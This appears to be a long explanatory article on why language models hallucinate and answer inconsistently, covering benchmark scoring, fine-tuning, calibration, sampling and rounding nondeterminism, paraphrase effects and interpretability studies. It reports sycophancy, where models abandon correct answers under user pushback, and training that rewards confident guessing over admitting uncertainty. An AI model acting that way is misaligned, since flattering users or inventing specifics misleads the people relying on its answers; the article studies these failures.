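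Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a technique against hallucination by running all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The technique was a two-sample check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise "I don't know". The table gives average scores per question without and with the check.

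| Model | Ordinary prompt, errors free | Ordinary prompt, errors cost 1 | Open rubric, errors free | Open rubric, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

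The first column shows accuracy, the figure developers normally report. The check lowers it for every model, including GPT-5, which drops from 0.49 to 0.42. The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second, and for GPT-5 it falls from 44% to 14%. The check removes about four wrong answers for every right answer it loses. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show only the lost right answers.

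Under open rubrics, the check helps all four models whether or not errors carry a penalty. When errors carry no penalty (the third column), the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the check picks the better of the two answers instead. The gains in that column therefore show that a second attempt can slightly improve accuracy, not that abstaining no longer loses points.

The second column also shows that a penalty for wrong answers favours the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Telling the model about it also lets the model adapt. Without the check, stating the one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with the check and an ordinary prompt than with the stated penalty and no check. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.28 with the check alone. Even when told the penalty, these two models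 evidently gave many wrong answers that they could have avoided by comparing two attempts.

At higher penalties, the models were clearly overconfident. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

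Kalai and colleagues didn't train any model under the new scoring, so their experiment doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if the main benchmarks changed. It shows that different scoring would make a known technique look better, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. The researchers used default settings throughout and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of the four models.

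Some evaluations have started to penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, uses a "net score" of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than ordinary accuracy, but note that 50% is not the right threshold for every use and suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

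### Other pressures in post-training

Like scoring, supervised fine-tuning (the part of post-training that uses example answers) can teach models to guess. The people who write the examples may know things that the model doesn't. If an example answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", and nothing in pretraining supports that answer, the example trains the model to name a specific place without any basis.

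Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this worry on PaLM 2-S, an older Google base model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

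The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, it had memorised all the examples and the harm was much greater. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts had 37.5% accuracy on new questions at the early stop and 25.8% at the end. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. After equally long fine-tuning on facts the model knew well, accuracy on those questions was about 98%. The tests measured accuracy, not how often the model declined to answer, so they show that its answers got worse but give only indirect evidence that it had learned to guess.

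Later work suggests that the mix of facts matters as well as the amount. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, so that they could control which facts a model had seen. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for other people it had already learned about. Accuracy on real-world questions fell too. Even a few new facts sharply reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar facts of the same type. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. Most of these experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, although the researchers repeated the main ones on models of up to 32 billion.

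Training on people's ratings can also encourage guessing. Developers often collect ratings of competing answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the assistant to score highly with the reward model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, which trains the assistant to be overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about fluency and detail. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, an assistant can raise its score by inventing specifics. Human raters may plausibly share these preferences, but Leng and colleagues' finding is about reward models, not directly about raters.

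Post-training also tends to damage calibration, which a model needs to apply any confidence threshold. In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for the meaning of answers instead of their exact wording. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

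Base models from four families were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The explanation is similar to the one for the small calibration gap after pretraining. If the models were poorly calibrated, there would be an easy way to lower their training loss. Reinforcement learning in post-training has a different objective, and models that had been through it were no longer reliably calibrated. Base models also lost calibration when they wrote out their reasoning first. According to the group, a calibrated model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is hard if the answer depends on a long calculation.

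In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and tested it on a competition exam. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but it became more overconfident. The average excess of confidence over accuracy, counted only where confidence was too high, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

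Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the reward depends only on the total probability of correct responses, so a model can get the maximum by putting all its probability on a single correct response. A model that spread its probability over several correct responses would get the same reward, so they go too far in claiming that every optimal model must choose just one. But the reward doesn't discourage this either, and a model that has learned to put all its probability on one response in training may do the same on new problems that it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because correct responses tend to be the confident ones, and strengthening them raises confidence that is already too high.

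### Objections to the incentive account

Users rarely say how much harm a mistake would do. Two people may ask the same question about a drug, one for a quiz and the other because they are about to take it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompts are more realistic than open rubrics in this respect. A good result with open rubrics shows that a model can follow instructions about caution, but not whether it will choose the right level of caution without them.

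Classifying every answer as right, wrong or an abstention is also crude. "Probably in the 1990s" is useful but fits none of the three well. Under the formal definition, a biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. The preprint calls the scheme "a false trichotomy" but defends it as better than the usual choice between right and wrong. That defence is reasonable for short factual questions like those in SimpleQA, but less so for the long answers that many people want from assistants.

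Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, cannot choose between guessing and abstaining because it only computes the next token. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns in text and carry no information about what it knows, so rewards cannot teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they offer their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks those that fail. It prevented all false answers in their tests.

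Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that "guessing" is a loose word for what a model does. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions with an ordinary prompt and on 1.5% when told to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers. The probabilities are also informative, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that those of base models matched how often the answers were right. The oracle's success shows that checking against a database works for claims the database covers, but it isn't evidence against the incentive explanation. Ackermann and Emanuilov also describe the argument they criticize too broadly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the origin of hallucinations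 to pretraining and use incentives mainly to explain why they persist.

It is harder to answer the narrower objection that a penalty makes it worthwhile to abstain on questions the model would get wrong but doesn't identify those questions. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that the four models identified them poorly, or made poor use of the information they had about which ones they would get wrong. The errors Hu and colleagues studied could be especially hard to identify, because the models often answered questions about the separate facts correctly and then picked the wrong scientist. A threshold would catch such an error only if the model's confidence happened to be low.

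Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a model to know its limits than to know the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, and they say that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. This example is easy because the model should decline everything. They also note that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be on each question. Large assistants have this kind of partial knowledge of most subjects, so they face the harder task.

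## Why does the same model answer the same question differently?

A model with only partial knowledge of a subject may give several answers similar probabilities, and small factors then determine which one the user sees. The software is usually designed to draw tokens at random, and the computers running the model round their results slightly differently between runs. The wording of the question and what the user writes after the first answer also affect the response. Because these sources of variation are separate, a developer can make a model produce identical output for identical input and still see its answer change when someone rewords the question.

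### Random draws

A model first computes a raw score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an invented example of a model that handles a shop's refund requests. It can look up the order, pass the case to a person, ask the customer a question or deny the request. For simplicity, each action is a single token, and the scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column of the table gives the chance that two independent runs choose different actions, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

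| Temperature | Look up order | Pass to a person | Ask a question | Deny request | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 68% |

Even at a temperature of 0.5, where one action is much more likely than the others, about a quarter of pairs of runs start differently. One different token at the start can change the search, the decision and the outcome for the customer.

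Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, either k = 2 or p = 0.8 would leave only two options, looking up the order (now 76%) and passing the case on (now 24%). The model would then never deny the request at this step, but its runs would still differ.

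The random seed completely determines the draws, so a run with the same seed repeats exactly if everything else is the same. Often something else has changed. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memories of earlier conversations, live databases and the version of the model among the things that can differ between two runs. Someone who types the same question on Monday and on Friday may therefore be giving the model two different inputs without knowing it.

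### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the model doesn't sample words at random, so its answer should always be the same. In practice the answer often varies because of how computers round numbers.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which is not much more precise than this. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that bfloat16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

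Rounding alone can't explain why two runs differ, because a computer that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with a test in which a graphics processor multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and every result was identical to the last digit.

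The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because graphics processors are efficient when they do many calculations at once. Each request involves many long sums. When the batch is large, every core of the processor has enough work, so each core can do a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions. The last digits of one user's result therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users' requests.

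These small rounding differences matter mostly when two tokens have similar probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature zero, the first run wrote "know" and the second wrote "have", and the texts diverged from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

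Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open Chinese model, at temperature zero. The server returned 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted different texts, so it doesn't show how often a user would get conflicting answers.

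The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a later version for SGLang, a widely available program for running models, that slows generation by about 34% on average. That version also makes runs with a fixed seed repeatable at temperatures above zero, but LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. LLM-42 may cause less delay. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it enforces identical output only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how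 many do.

Rounding can also change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is about three problems. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation was 1 point. This model writes long chains of reasoning, so near ties between possible next words have many more chances to occur. Two models that gave shorter answers varied by less than 2 points on AIME. Doing the arithmetic in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation.

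The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads that run in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it, because the calculations that produce a model's answer normally include no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. The repeated multiplication supports the lab's account, and Yuan and colleagues' data are compatible with it, since their runs differed in batch size and hardware.

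### Rewording the question

A server with all these fixes could still give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. Suppose it always answers "What does PGGB stand for?" with "PanGenome Graph Builder" and always answers "What is PGGB short for?" with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". It would pass any test of repeatability. The two questions are different strings of tokens, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that they produce the same answer.

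In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this on 13 models with questions from two factual tests and two mathematics tests. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks discarded any that were too similar to the original or had changed its meaning. The models answered at temperature zero. The researchers then compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings.

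Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority grade was within half a point of its original accuracy, yet 16% of the questions had a different grade. Overall, up to 23% of questions changed grade, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different grades. Accuracy changes less because gains and losses cancel out. For example, if rewording 100 questions makes eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 16 answers have changed.

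Some of these changes may have other causes. Human annotators agreed that only 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked asked exactly the same thing as the original question. Four of the models were OpenAI's, which run on shared servers, where even temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable output. The newest of them was GPT-4.1, so the results are out of date.

The same pattern appears in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. A hospital that checked only accuracy wouldn't know that a diagnosis could depend on how a doctor phrased the question.

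*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting a problem as correct only if the model was right under every wording. The researchers took 500 problems from each of three tests and changed the style, names, units, layout or setting to produce an average of about 20 variations per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered at temperature zero. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, got 93.4% of the school mathematics problems right in their original wording and 99.2% right in at least one wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording.

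The last figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that got each of 20 rewordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Language models also wrote the variations, checked them and graded the answers, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare these judgements with people's. When the researchers gave these tasks to different models, the share of problems on which some rewording broke a right answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, although the ranking of the eight models tested barely changed.

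One of the paper's examples is doubtful. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. A variation turns it into a series of questions, such as how thick the third book is, and Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The paper prints only part of this variation, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right.

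Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more right answers than they gain when problems are reworded, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this is inevitable, because a model that already gets 95% of problems right has only 5% left to gain. More usefully, they found that the most damaging changes left the substance of the problem alone. Reordering its paragraphs or setting it in an artist's studio turned more right answers into wrong ones than most other changes.

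Formatting can have a similar effect. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, found that trivial changes to a prompt's layout could shift accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, though that is an extreme case from older models.

A model's score can also depend on the language of the question, although part of the difference comes from phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared scores on English and Spanish versions of multiple-choice tests. Because a model can favour an option for its more natural wording, the study also wrote each option in several ways and used the version the model gave the highest probability. For models with one to eight billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between the languages by 1.5–2.5 points on ARC, a test of school science, and by 0.3–1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. These are differences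 in total scores, so they don't show how often a model would give incompatible answers to the same question in English and Spanish.

### Objections and self-checks

When a user questions a correct answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", a model may abandon it. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. The model computes its second answer from the whole conversation, which now includes the objection and perhaps the user's own suggestion, and either can make a different answer more probable. Changing an answer is a fault when the answer was right and the user gave no good reason to change it, but people often object because something is wrong.

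In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then argued against their answers. The models changed from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%. When a model's first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argued for the correct one, so a model that simply accepted every rebuttal would also have corrected its wrong answers. All three models are now well out of date.

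A model can also contradict itself without any pressure. In 2023, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues had models answer questions, then asked the same models in a separate prompt whether the answers were correct. ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. GPT-4's answers and verdicts agreed only 76% of the time. They can conflict because the answer depends on the probability of "15" after one text, while the verdict depends on the probability of "True" after a different text. Developers can use such disagreements to look for errors, although a model may also judge its own wrong answers to be correct.

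### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models in most of these experiments are old or small. For the best models of late 2026, the most informative test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November. It contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that have different names, order or layout. At least three out of four people had to solve the original, and at least one of a panel of earlier models had to get each prompt wrong.

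The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, with the providers' default sampling settings. If a model was right c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six right answers give 1, five give 5/15 or one third, and four give 1/15. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 tries are right. One wrong answer in 24 tries therefore lowers a family's score from 1 to one third.

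| Model | One try right | All four tries right, same prompt | All 16 tries right, whole family | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%. When one right answer in 16 was enough, the top 12 models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but don't always use it. But requiring only one success in 16 tries, spread over four prompts, is lenient, and a model could pass some questions by luck.

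GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were mostly concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time, so asking it the same question again would rarely have helped. If it had failed independently on 2.2% of tries, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it did much better than that. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts on which its answers varied.

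Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together had only 11 failures. Some detail of that variant evidently misled models from different companies. Some variants have a different correct answer from the original, however, so not every such failure is strictly an inconsistency.

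The test is harder on models than everyday use because the researchers selected prompts that had made earlier models fail. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in an image, made up 73% of the wrong answers, while the top nine models got 83–97% of the text-only families right on all 16 tries. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased its score from 63.1% to 80.5%, but its score on vision tasks rose only 3 points. The smallest models sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

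On the original prompts, people working without a calculator or other tools answered correctly 90.8% of the time. Each person tried each prompt only once, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### How small error rates add up

If each try succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that n tries all succeed is rⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable has about a 90% chance of getting all ten of ten tries right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) and a 37% chance of getting all of a hundred right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). For a 99% chance of a hundred successes in a row, it would need to be right 99.99% of the time.

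The chance of getting every answer right depends on whether the tries are independent. Suppose a model always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and the rest right. If someone picks one question at random and asks it a hundred times, there is a 99% chance that every answer will be right. If they ask a hundred different questions, the chance falls back to 37%. A long task is usually more like the hundred different questions, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still be unreliable on long tasks. The formula is only a rough guide to such tasks, because the model may correct a mistake along the way or build every later step on it.

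## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing questions with answers, but researchers also record and then change the calculations inside a model to see how a false answer arises. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declined to answer by default, but a familiar name could suppress this default even when the model lacked the information to answer. Studies of other models support parts of this account, but their findings differ on which response is the default and whether a small set of components causes hallucinations.

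### Finding features and changing them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token. Attention heads add information from other tokens to the list, and blocks of neurons process it further. The last list determines the probability of each possible next token. Anyone with the model's files can read these numbers, but they come without labels for what they represent. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because the same neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts.

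Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a pattern, and each a is the strength of that pattern at that moment. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 patterns for the small Chinese model Qwen3-1.7B. There, h has 2,048 numbers and the sum uses 50 of the patterns. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the labels depend partly on judgement.

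The next step is to link features into a circuit by mapping which ones raise or lower the activity of others. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas raised the activity of features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to raise the probability of "Austin".

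Such a map is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features inside the model. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features helped produce the original answer.

### Predicting an error and causing one

Without an intervention, researchers can easily mistake a sign of an error for its cause. Many studies train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

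A high AUROC doesn't mean that the model uses the information the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network. A probe may even be detecting a property of the question. For example, if a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can do well by detecting mentions of recent years.

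*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation patterns that predict wrong answers can also be used to correct them. The researchers trained probes on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. In the five largest, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.73. The researchers then steered each model by adding to its activations, as it ran, the pattern that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They tried six strengths, and steering did not correct a single wrong answer in any model at any strength.

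Roy and colleagues counted a steered answer as corrected only if it was right, which made the test demanding. Steering can't make a model supply a fact it never stored, so the result doesn't rule out that the pattern affects whether a model answers at all. They also changed only one layer at one position, and acknowledge that a more elaborate intervention might succeed.

Good causal tests include controls. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), researchers identified neurons associated with invented references, switched them off, amplified them, and compared the results with switching off the same number of random neurons. It also helps to repeat the test under different conditions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes steering a model that operates web pages and sometimes refers to page elements that don't exist. The effect of the steering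 pattern depended on the prompt's format, which suggests that the pattern captured something about the format as well as hallucination.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", as a base model might. When a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

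In the second case, the word "sport" still activated features that favour naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated these features, so declining appeared to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further.

When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, the name activated features for known people and known answers. These reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

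The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features in the original model. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

The same circuit may explain why the model sometimes hallucinates without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt, while Batson's activated none. When the team strongly suppressed these features in the Karpathy prompt, the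 model eventually declined to name a paper by him as well.

On this account, the model recognises Karpathy's name but lacks the fact, and recognition is enough to suppress its default of not answering. Once it has started to answer, a famous paper in his field is a plausible continuation. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar gap between familiarity and accuracy in the Bielik models. A measure of how widely a model's activity spreads could show that the name "Roman Lewandowicz" was unfamiliar, but not whether the model was about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with an invented world championship.

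Not every intervention on Claude worked as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer. The changes to the features also had to be large compared with their normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence is also limited because the maps come from a substitute model with 30 million features, which only approximates Claude. The researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. Their explanation of how the circuit misfires rests on a single detailed example, so it shows one way hallucination can happen but not how common that way is.

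### Known and unknown names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a related mechanism in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B (the figures give the number of parameters in billions). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they calculated

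separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature with a score near 1 is active for almost all known names and almost no unknown ones. Reversing the subtraction finds features that are active mainly for unknown names. The best features worked for all four categories. For example, a feature for known names was active for the film "12 Angry Men", and a feature for unknown names was active for the invented title "20 Angry Men".

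The researchers then asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the model's refusal rate to nearly 100%, and removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model hallucinate. In one case, the model invented a baseball career and a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

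The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. When a model answers a question about a film, certain attention heads carry facts from the film's title to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads give less weight to the title, even for films the model could normally recall facts about.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, but the features affected refusals in the assistant versions. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a mechanism that pretraining had produced. This fits the account of Claude, in which conversational prompts raised the activation of the "can't answer" features.

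### The search for hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons associated with false answers. They had each model answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, a common test, ten times each at temperature 1. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. For every neuron, they measured its contribution to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer:

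contribution of neuron j = size of neuron j's output / size of the layer's total output

They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, the "H-Neurons", made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had about 35 among its 348,160 neurons. The table shows how often classifiers correctly judged whether an answer was false, first using random neurons and then using the same number of H-Neurons.

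| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% → 76.9% | 56.0% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% → 78.4% | 59.4% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% → 70.1% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% → 81.0% | 52.8% → 69.5% | 57.4% → 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% → 83.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
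| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% → 82.7% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every case except one. Llama 3.1 8B's H-Neurons did worse on questions about invented things, such as the maker of a non-existent medicine. The classifiers still worked on the base models, which is consistent with the theory of Kalai and colleagues that hallucination originates in pretraining, although it shows only that the predictive signal was already present in those models.

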